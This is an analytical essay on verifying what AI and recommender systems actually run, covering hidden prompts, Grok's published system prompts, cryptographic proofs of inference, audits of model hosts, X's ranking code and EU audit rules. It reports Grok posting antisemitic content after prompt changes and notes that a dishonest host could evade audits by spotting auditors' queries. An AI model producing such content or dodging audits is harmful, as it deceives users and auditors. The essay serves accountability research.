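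Billed token counts sometimes suggest that a model is receiving more text than the user sent. In October 2026, Parikh asked many models for today's date through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models (*Forty Questions*, 2026). The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message, so a long fixed text was apparently being added before the question. Parikh could not read the text or tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer had added it. Five other models gave the correct date although their bills showed no added text, so bills do not show everything a model is given.

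### Grok's published prompts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

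xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reported. It also promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to the public prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Because the prompt was public, outsiders could look there for a cause straight away. Fortune (2025) quoted the programmer Lucas Hansen, who linked Grok's shift to the right to the new prompt, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the antisemitic posts followed the change.

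xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had changed code "upstream" of the bot. For 16 hours, outdated code made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI blamed instructions that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and should reply "just like a human". The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*).

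If xAI's explanation is right, the line that outsiders found was at most part of the cause, and they could not have found the rest in a file of prompts because the fault was in the code that supplied the bot's input. Outsiders also could not check the explanation, which conveniently blamed an accident more than a deliberate and public instruction.

The dated record of prompts was more useful for studying gradual changes. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same questions. According to The Decoder's summary, by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt only partly controlled the model.

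The next version, Grok 4, had faults that its prompt did not explain. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up Musk's. Willison found in the public record of changes that xAI had added a line requiring "independent analysis". In a comment in the same file, xAI promised to fix the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025). Readers could see the temporary repair in the published prompt, but not the fault, which came from how the model used its search tool.

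### Proving that a decision followed a rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem for automated decisions such as loans, visas and tax audits. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

Publishing source code is insufficient partly because it leaves out what a system learns in training, such as the lender's −3. Even a readable rule may not be the one in use. Some American election officials, for example, have run updated voting software in place of the certified version. A system that learns from every query may change before anyone finishes reading it. The ranking code that X has published may also differ from the code it runs.

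Lotteries are particularly hard to verify. The US State Department allocates 50,000 visas a year by lottery, and publishing the code would not show whether officials had rerun it until a favoured applicant won. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating every draw from one random starting number that no single party controls, so that others can repeat the calculation.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because an operator can prove things about a rule while keeping it secret. A tax authority, for example, has good reason to keep its audit rules secret, since people who knew exactly what triggers an audit could avoid one. The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, in which the operator publishes a number calculated from the rule and a random key. The number does not reveal the rule, but the operator cannot later pass off a different rule as the original.

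The lender could commit to its weights for income and district, 1 and 0. Suppose the last weight, 0.5, is public, so everyone knows that it approves a loan if h is at least 2. For each secret weight w, the lender picks a random number r, calculates 2ʷ × 3ʳ and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23:

```
income:    w = 1, r = 2    2¹ × 3² = 18     remainder 18
district:  w = 0, r = 5    2⁰ × 3⁵ = 243    remainder 13
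```

An applicant who earns $40,000 and lives in the district has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. The applicant raises the first commitment to the fourth power and multiplies it by the second. The result, 18⁴ × 13, leaves the remainder 6. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this 6 is a commitment to the applicant's score, h = 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4, with the random number 4 × 2 + 5 = 13. The lender reveals 4 and 13, and the applicant checks that 2⁴ × 3¹³ also leaves 6. The score must have come from the committed weights, but the applicant still does not know what they are, because weights of 2 and −4 would also give 4.

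If the lender had secretly used −3 for the district, the score would be 1. To hide this, it would need an r for which 2¹ × 3ʳ leaves a remainder of 6. With numbers this small, it would soon find that r = 1 works. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and bases that the lender did not choose, and nobody knows a feasible way to find such an r on an ordinary computer.

Two applicants who compared their scores might be able to work out the weights. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that the score behind the 6 is at least 2 without revealing the score itself. In a common design, the lender must answer an unpredictable challenge. If its claim is false, it can answer correctly only by extraordinary luck. Random numbers mixed into the answer hide the score.

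In Kroll and colleagues' general scheme, the operator publishes cryptographic commitments to its rule, the input and the decision, then proves that the rule turns that input into that decision. Anyone can check that the commitment to the rule is the same in every case. If somebody sues, a court can order the operator to reveal what it committed to.

A rule can be unjust even if it is applied consistently. The lender could commit to −3 and prove that it had applied that number to everyone in the district. A regulator would have to demand a further proof that the district makes no difference. The lender in the example could give that proof by revealing the 0 and the 5 behind its second commitment.

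### Checking what runs on a server

Software developers have a simpler method, called reproducible builds, for programs that people download. When they turn source code into a program, they keep out anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day, so that everyone who builds the same source gets an identical file. Independent builders can then calculate a short number from their file, called a fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprint of the program that the developer distributes. A mismatch shows that something other than the public source went into one of the files. The builders must start from the right source, though. If they had all used the XZ Utils release files, their copies would have contained the backdoor too, and the fingerprints would have matched.

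People who download a model can compare fingerprints too, but they can rarely rebuild its weights, because even small changes in the order of calculations alter the result of training. Comparing fingerprints also checks only the copy on their own computer.

Attested hardware lets users make the same check on somebody else's server. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 chip, where this protection reduced output by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4 per cent with one. A commercial service could accept that slowdown. But users have to trust the chip's maker, and the signature covers only the software inside the protected area, so an operator might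 still add text to a question before it gets there.

With a zero-knowledge proof for a neural network, the operator commits to the weights and proves that those weights produced the answer, so nobody has to trust a chip. This used to be practical only for tiny networks, but proving times have fallen quickly. One early system took about an hour to prove a single run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a newer one takes 22 seconds. Another takes about 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. The largest model that *FlashProve-Next* lists has 400 billion weights, and its proof takes about 72 times as long per chip as the model normally takes to process the prompt.

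Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. It also proposes a faster method, in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. This gives weaker assurance because each check covers only part of the calculation. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly proves only a sample of a network's layers, and it handled a model with 70 billion weights in a single run.

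The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes such systems as "early-stage infrastructure". According to *FlashProve-Next*, the existing full proofs cover a simplified version of the model that a company serves, and leave out hidden prompts and hidden reasoning. That omission is serious because, if xAI's account of July 2025 is right, the company could have proved that Grok was running the correct weights throughout, and the proof would not have helped.

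### Testing hosts against open weights

Many companies host the same open models and charge by the token. They can save money by rounding the weights to fewer digits (quantization) or by quietly serving a cheaper model. Because the weights are open, anyone with suitable hardware can check for this by running the original and comparing outputs, without the operator's cooperation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from each host and from Meta's released Llama weights. They counted the positions at which two replies had the same character and calculated

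D = (average match between two original replies) + (average match between two host replies) − 2 × (average match between an original and a host reply).

If the three averages were 90, 130 and 85 matches, D would be 90 + 130 − 2 × 85 = 50. For identical models D should be close to zero, and the auditor can compare the original with itself to work out how large D gets by chance.

In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services run by nine companies produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and some services' outputs differed as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together.ai, which passed every test. He disclosed the connection and did not share the results with the company before publication.

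A host can fail this test without having swapped the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to models with the correct weights, and the 2024 test wrongly rejected them 67 per cent of the time. The paper's own test, which offers a model several equivalent tools, such as rival email services, and records which it picks, raised false alarms in 7 per cent of such cases. *DiFR* (2025) compared four hosts of a small Llama model with the original and found one close to it and three further off. Heavy quantization or a harmless difference in formatting could explain those three results.

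Even so, the differences can matter to users. *Token Arena* (2026) tested 19 services offering OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and their scores on one mathematics test varied by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The largest of these audits suggests that outright swaps are rare on OpenRouter. Parikh asked for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a sound", and compared them with the usual answers of 94 known models. Of 96 services offering 13 open models, 92 matched the model they advertised. A slightly altered copy still resembles its original more than any other model, so this result is not directly comparable with the 2024 one. When Parikh compared services that offered the same model, 22 differed from the rest.

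One of the four mismatches was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth was a service advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4, and it sometimes gave its name as Gemma. The best evidence was that three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts for that text. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. Judging by the bills, four of ten Maverick requests that let OpenRouter choose the host went to this service. The host insisted that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report to the host, the service had disappeared from OpenRouter.

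A dishonest host that was careful would swap only some of its replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for this by running the open weights on each reply and measuring how surprising the text would be as output from the advertised model. It first adjusts for settings that affect every reply, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In 13 of 16 set-ups, 200 requests costing under $0.16 gave it at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a host that swapped a tenth of its replies. The 2024 test never detected such a host once the researchers had adjusted it to tolerate honest differences in settings. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the new test had only a 7 per cent chance of detecting the host even when it swapped a quarter of its replies. A host could also evade the test by recognising an auditor's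 questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

Outsiders can compare resellers of closed models with the developer's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent on a medical test through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such services, so some published findings may describe the wrong model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms, mostly services selling expensive closed models.

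These comparisons use the official service as the standard, so they cannot show whether the developer itself is running the model it describes. Outsiders who had saved old answers might notice a change, but they would have no copy of the closed model to test the service against.

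## What did outsiders learn from X's published ranking code?

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It published code in March 2023 and again in January 2026, after replacing most of the system. Readers of the code learned how the company weighs different user reactions against each other, and once found that a former executive had misdescribed a change. Researchers had to run experiments without the code to learn how the feed affects users.

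### How the feed is built

When a user opens the "For You" feed, X's software collects a few thousand recent posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from other accounts, and the software finds those posts by comparing numbers that represent the user's interests with numbers that represent each post. It then drops duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked.

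For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. X (2026) gives the formula that combines the estimates:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Employees choose the weights in this formula rather than having a network learn them in training, so "action weights" is a clearer name. Likes and replies have positive action weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, the software picks the 50 posts with the highest scores. A last filter removes spam, gore and similar content, and 35 posts reach the user, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code as of August 2026.

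### Two releases and their gaps

When Twitter announced the 2023 release, it said it had left out the trained model and the training data to protect users' privacy and safety. It also withheld the code for advertisements and anything that might help people get round its protections. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that outsiders therefore could not run the system to see why it had recommended a particular tweet.

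Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the list of action weights, which no major platform had published before. The weights were not in the code because Twitter changed them often and stored them separately, so it had to publish them separately.

Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to update it every four weeks (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026)). The version released ten days later makes its predictions with a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) that X adapted from its Grok model. Engineers had previously defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image (heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). The transformer instead works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

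At least one specialist has misdescribed how the two systems differ. Narayanan's account of the 2023 formula shows that it already used predicted probabilities. But Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 version ranked posts by how many likes and replies they had received, whereas the new one predicts what a user will do.

The code X published in January included the ranking formula but not its numbers. Programmers could see that the formula multiplied the chance of a reply by a constant called REPLY_WEIGHT, but X had removed the file containing the values, according to Mintlify's documentation of the code. X said it did this "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and objected that it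 gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks, could not reproduce the feed because the trained model was missing. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased even if the code is sensible.

When X published the code, Musk presented it as a victory for transparency. He admitted that the algorithm was "dumb", but wrote that people could at least watch X struggle to improve it, and that "no other social media companies do this". He was right about the other companies, but that doesn't help anyone audit X.

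X later filled some of the gaps. In May it added a small, two-layer trained model so that people could run the whole process on their own computers. On August 13 it published the action weights and much of the code that hides posts or limits their reach. The company said it wanted people to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their ..." (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026).

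| Part of the system | March 2023 | January 2026 | Added by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for ranking posts | Much of it | Much of it | More, including production settings |
| Action weights | Yes, in a separate file | No | Yes |
| Trained model | No | No | A small version only |
| Training data | No | No | No |
| Code for limiting posts' reach | Partly | Very little | Much of it |
| Code for advertisements | No | No | Placement in the feed, but not the auction |

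*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, also lists the instructions X gives to the AI model that judges posts and several severity cut-offs that X had replaced with the dummy value 9.99.

Because X published the action weights in August, it is hard to believe that security had required it to hide them in January. X may have strengthened its defences in between, or it may have overestimated the danger. (Musk has also promised to publish the company's entire codebase and let outsiders check that it matches the running system, which is a separate problem.)

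### Which post comes first?

Suppose the model gives post A a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply from a certain user. Post B has a 20 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a reply. If all other actions are ignored, the scores are:

A = 0.10 × (like weight) + 0.01 × (reply weight)
B = 0.20 × (like weight)

So A comes first only if a reply has more than ten times the action weight of a like.

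A reply carried far more weight relative to a like in 2023 than in August 2026. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *Engagement Weight Calculator* both list the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a ratio of 27. These had replaced an earlier set, probably the one in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, where a reply was worth 27 reposts and a like half a repost. In August 2026 the weights were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten.

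| Published action weights | Like | Reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| 2023, after an update | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| August 2026, if user and author follow each other | 0.5 | 20 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| December 2026 | 0.708 | 5 | 0.121 | 0.142 |

The like weight in the December row comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each new version of the code by an X user called Mick. The row also uses the earlier ordinary reply weight of 5, an assumption that is likely to be right because the figure for mutual followers was still 20.

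A reader who had only January's code could not have told which post would win, and neither could someone who relied on the wrong press report. Social Media Today (2023) repeated a list that valued likes at 30 and replies at 1, under which B wins by 6.00 to 3.01. The list's values may have come from a simpler ranking step elsewhere in the system.

The action weights are not enough without the code, either. In August the two posts tied at 0.10, but the code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, so B would drop to 0.075 if the user followed only A's author. The code also reduces the scores of later posts by the same author. If k posts by that author are already ahead, it multiplies the next one's score by

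0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

which gives 1 for the first post, 0.625 for the second and 0.4375 for the third.

Both posts' scores also depend on the predictions of 10, 1 and 20 per cent, which are made up here. In the real feed, a trained model produces these predictions, and X has published neither the model nor its training data. Outsiders know how X uses the predictions, but without the predictions themselves they still can't explain why a particular user saw a particular post.

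The formula multiplies each action's weight by the predicted probability that the user will take that action, but many readers overlooked the probabilities. Antipov (2026) wrote in the headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like. Others concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. In fact, if the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a user will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points for that user, and a 4.7 per cent chance of a like would offset the loss. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. X has since added a long comment to the code to explain this.

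### What careful readers could check

One of the better uses of the code so far was to check a statement by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In August 2026 a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's feed put engagement above everything else, and that self-described Democrats got more ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) notes that the reason for the difference between the parties is unclear.

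Bier replied that this was out of date. He wrote that the system had been learning from angry replies to show people more of the same, and that X had therefore given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July (Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026)).

In the published code, the change adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 instead of multiplying it by 15, so the weight rises fourfold to 20. The increase applies only to original posts, and only if the user and the author follow each other. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has an 8 per cent chance of a reply and a friend's holiday photo has 3 per cent. Replies used to contribute 0.40 points to the stranger's post and 0.15 to the friend's. They now contribute 0.60 to the friend's post, so it can overtake the stranger's. This makes Bier's explanation plausible.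 But he also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, and nobody can check that from the code, because it depends on what people post and how they react.

The code also showed outsiders that by 2026 X had started rewarding posts for making people pause. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula did not do this, since it favours trash that people stare at but would never share. The August 2026 formula multiplied the time a user was predicted to spend on a post by 0.004 and added the result to the post's score. If the prediction is in plain seconds, 25 seconds add as many points as post B scored in total.

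Since August, readers have also been able to follow smaller changes. According to Mick, the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 47.52 in late September and 52.272 in mid-October, exactly 10 per cent each time, and had reached 55.72 by early December. Without the code, users might have noticed a slightly different feed but could not have told what X had changed.

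Some readers have drawn more from the code than it can support. Amnesty International (2025) concluded from a technical assessment of the published system that X's design played "a central role" in spreading the false stories behind the racist riots in Britain in 2024. The code shows that the system rewarded replies, angry or not. But X first published it more than a year before the riots and without the trained model, so any claim about how far particular stories spread needs other evidence. Gregor Wiedemann writes in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's own posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. The 2023 code labelled posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans, but Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to compare how such posts were doing, and labelling a post does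 not in itself boost it. Wiedemann's finding that the 2026 version is less transparent than it looks is better supported, because a preference can now be hidden in what the transformer has learned.

X's "Under the Hood" page lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing how the system has treated their account and posts (Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*). Someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts will learn more from that file than from the source code, though they still rely on X for the answer.

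### Does publication help people game the feed?

People have tried to use the published code to game the feed. Within days of the January release, a post telling users how to get their posts ranked higher had more than 350,000 views. PiunikaWeb (2026) advised readers to leave "hooks" that invite replies and to be "slightly contrarian". *x-algo* (2026) is a toolkit, built from the May release, that scores and rewrites a user's posts. At that time X was still hiding the action weights, and Thickstun said that people could not possibly draw such conclusions from what it had released. Hiding the weights made people's advice worse but did not stop them from trying to game the feed.

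Knowing the numbers does help authors raise their posts' scores. With the August values, post A scores 0.10. If its author adds "Agree or disagree?" and the chance of a reply rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the score doubles to 0.20. This moves someone else's post down, even though post A is no better than before.

X responded in November by adding labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and in early December its software began checking these labels while building each feed. According to a description in the code, predicted replies add nothing to the score of a post labelled for reply bait. The author's trick would then lower the score to 0.05, half of what it was before. One switch that controls this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule is active.

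The code now also refers to a check for "copy link bait", a few months after X revealed that a copied link has an action weight of 20. People may have started begging for copied links, or X may have expected them to. No one seems to have measured manipulation before and after a release, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Secrecy probably didn't protect the action weights very well, judging by the questions Swire asks about it in the discussion of ordinary software. Anyone can write a hundred posts, see how many views each one gets and compare notes with others, at almost no cost or risk. Marketing firms did this for years before X published anything. Publication gives the same knowledge to people who can't afford to experiment, which arguably makes the competition for views fairer.

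There is a stronger case for keeping a few numbers in spam filters secret. A spammer who knows the exact score at which a filter acts can adjust a message until it scores just below it, and X seems to have redacted some cut-offs of this kind. Narayanan denied that gaming is an argument against transparency in principle, since platforms can detect it and redesign their systems to resist it, but he warned that this is harder for a company that has dismissed many of its engineers.

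### What experiments found without the code

Narayanan also argued that a feed's effects depend on a loop in which users react to what they see and the system learns from their reactions. Nobody can work out those effects by reading the code, so researchers need data and experiments. When Twitter published its code in 2023, it was also shutting down most of the data access researchers had relied on, so CSMaP's *Twitter's transparency theater* dismissed the release. Narayanan hoped for more from the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission has since acted against X.

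Researchers studied the feed without the company's cooperation by asking users to install browser extensions, which can record or rearrange a feed. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 users in February 2023, the month before the first code release (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). They asked each person about posts the algorithm had chosen and about the latest posts from accounts the person followed. The political posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer them to the chronological ones.

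That result fits the first formula Twitter published, a month later, in which a reply had 54 times the action weight of a like. But Milli and colleagues found it without the formula, and someone with only the formula could not have known that angry posts would benefit so much or that readers would dislike them.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) altered the feed themselves to find out whether such posts change people's feelings. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* describes an extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, it moved these posts down for some of 1,256 volunteers and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people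 who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The change was small for each person, but it took only ten days. The experiment also tested a remedy without needing X's cooperation.

The largest of these experiments ran in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed them more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and they began to follow conservative activists.

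Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who already used it. A likely reason is that they kept following the accounts it had led them to. This matters for any law that relies on letting users choose a chronological feed. Nobody could have predicted this result from the ranking code, which contains nothing about how long the algorithm's influence lasts.

The experiments don't explain their results. The *Nature* study compared one whole feed with another, so the conservative tilt could have come from the action weights, the trained model, or conservative activists being better at provoking reactions. Separating these causes would require changing one while holding the others fixed, and only X can do that with the real system.

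All three experiments also tested the feed of 2023 or 2024, before the Grok-based ranking that X published in January 2026. The newer code makes the next experiment easier to plan, because outsiders can now see when X changes an action weight and by how much. If researchers were recording volunteers' feeds in the summer of 2026, they could check whether ragebait fell after X raised the reply weight for friends.

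## What have transparency laws for recommender systems produced?

X published its ranking code voluntarily and chose what to leave out. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, gives large platforms less choice. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They must disclose different information to different people, but they don't have to publish source code.

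| Articles of the DSA | Who gets the information | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 27 and 38 | Users | The main criteria behind recommendations, and a feed that doesn't use profiling |
| 34, 35, 37 and 42 | Regulators, and the public in edited form | A yearly assessment of risks, the measures taken against them and an outside audit |
| 40 | Researchers | Public posts and, for approved projects, internal data |
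| 40, 69 and 72 | Regulators | Data, explanations and access to algorithms |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules on the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover.

### What users learn

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems "in plain and intelligible language" in their terms and conditions. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms need not list every parameter. A platform can therefore write that replies count for more than likes without giving any numbers, which would not have been enough to rank the two example posts on X.

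TikTok has also given reasons for recommending individual videos, but they were unreliable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed them. Researchers could catch this error because they knew what the accounts had done. A vaguer reason, such as a video's popularity, would have been much harder to disprove. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, explanatory features covered by that study had disappeared.

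Article 38 gives users the option of a feed that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from switching back automatically. Meta's auditors had earlier described the choice as "directly and easily accessible". The apps may have changed in between, but the court was more demanding than the auditors.

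Auditors need an experiment to check whether the feed without profiling really ignores a user's history. They could create two groups of accounts, have one watch diet videos for a week and the other football, and then switch both to that feed. Suppose diet videos make up 12 per cent of the next 500 videos shown to the first group and 4 per cent of the 500 shown to the second. If the feed ignored history, the expected gap would be zero, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A gap of 8 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, provided the videos were roughly independent of each other. Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with simulated users because auditors can use their current methods to show that an option exists but not how well it works.

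A 2023 experiment on X suggests that even a chronological feed that works as promised may have little effect on people who are used to the algorithmic one.

### What auditors concluded

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess at least once a year how their services, including recommender systems, might spread illegal content or harm elections, health, children or fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks, and an outside firm audits their compliance. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union gives platforms three months after receiving the audit to publish it with the risk assessment. They may remove confidential information from the public version, but must give regulators the full version and explain the cuts.

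Solarova and colleagues read the first audits of four platforms. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a setting and concluded that the setting influenced them, but did not report by how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the setting, and its two reports are nearly identical.

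KPMG was more candid, acknowledging that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender system to say whether the settings had worked throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion where KPMG acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors an incentive not to look closely, because a firm that notices missing evidence produces a worse report for its client than one that only checks that a button exists.

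Four reports by two firms are a small sample, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. The method is also a problem, because the standard the auditors followed grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, and engineers constantly adjust it, so a check on one day is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

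The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which a firm that depends on a platform for income becomes reluctant to criticise it. KPMG's report on TikTok shows that auditors sometimes criticise the platforms that pay them, but it is only one example. Possible remedies include requiring platforms to change auditors regularly and having the state fund the auditors.

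The Act already uses a better arrangement to pay for the Commission's supervision. Platforms pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, so a company with €20 billion in profit would pay at most €10 million. Platforms can't take the money to a more lenient regulator. The EU could fund audits in the same way, with the Commission choosing the auditors.

### What the risk reports left out

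A company that assesses its own risks can leave out inconvenient ones. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used the Grok chatbot on X to make sexualised images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. X had by then built Grok into its platform, yet none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

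Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 and could use it to rule on what companies may leave out.

Meta's reports included the risk of scam advertisements, but this seems to have had little effect. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from these advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports for Instagram and Facebook. Critics of transparency laws call it paper compliance when a company describes a problem every year without solving it.

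The reports can still be useful to a regulator, because a company that has described a risk in writing can't easily claim not to have known about it. The Commission made a similar point about TikTok, which had identified some of the dangers of its feed but, in the Commission's preliminary view, had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. But this is a slow way to fix problems, as the Commission had opened its case against Meta in April 2024.

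A company can also comply in a way that protects its business. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Krüger on YouTube. The company reportedly responded to regulatory pressure by adding safeguards to its recommender system, but designed them to limit their effect on watch time.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 lets researchers ask platforms for publicly visible data, such as posts, if they study risks to society and meet conditions on independence and data security. For internal data, a national regulator must first approve the researchers and their project. For X, TikTok, Meta and YouTube, that is the Irish regulator, because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

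The second route opened in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Such results could help explain the conservative tilt of X's feed if X has tested the possible causes separately.

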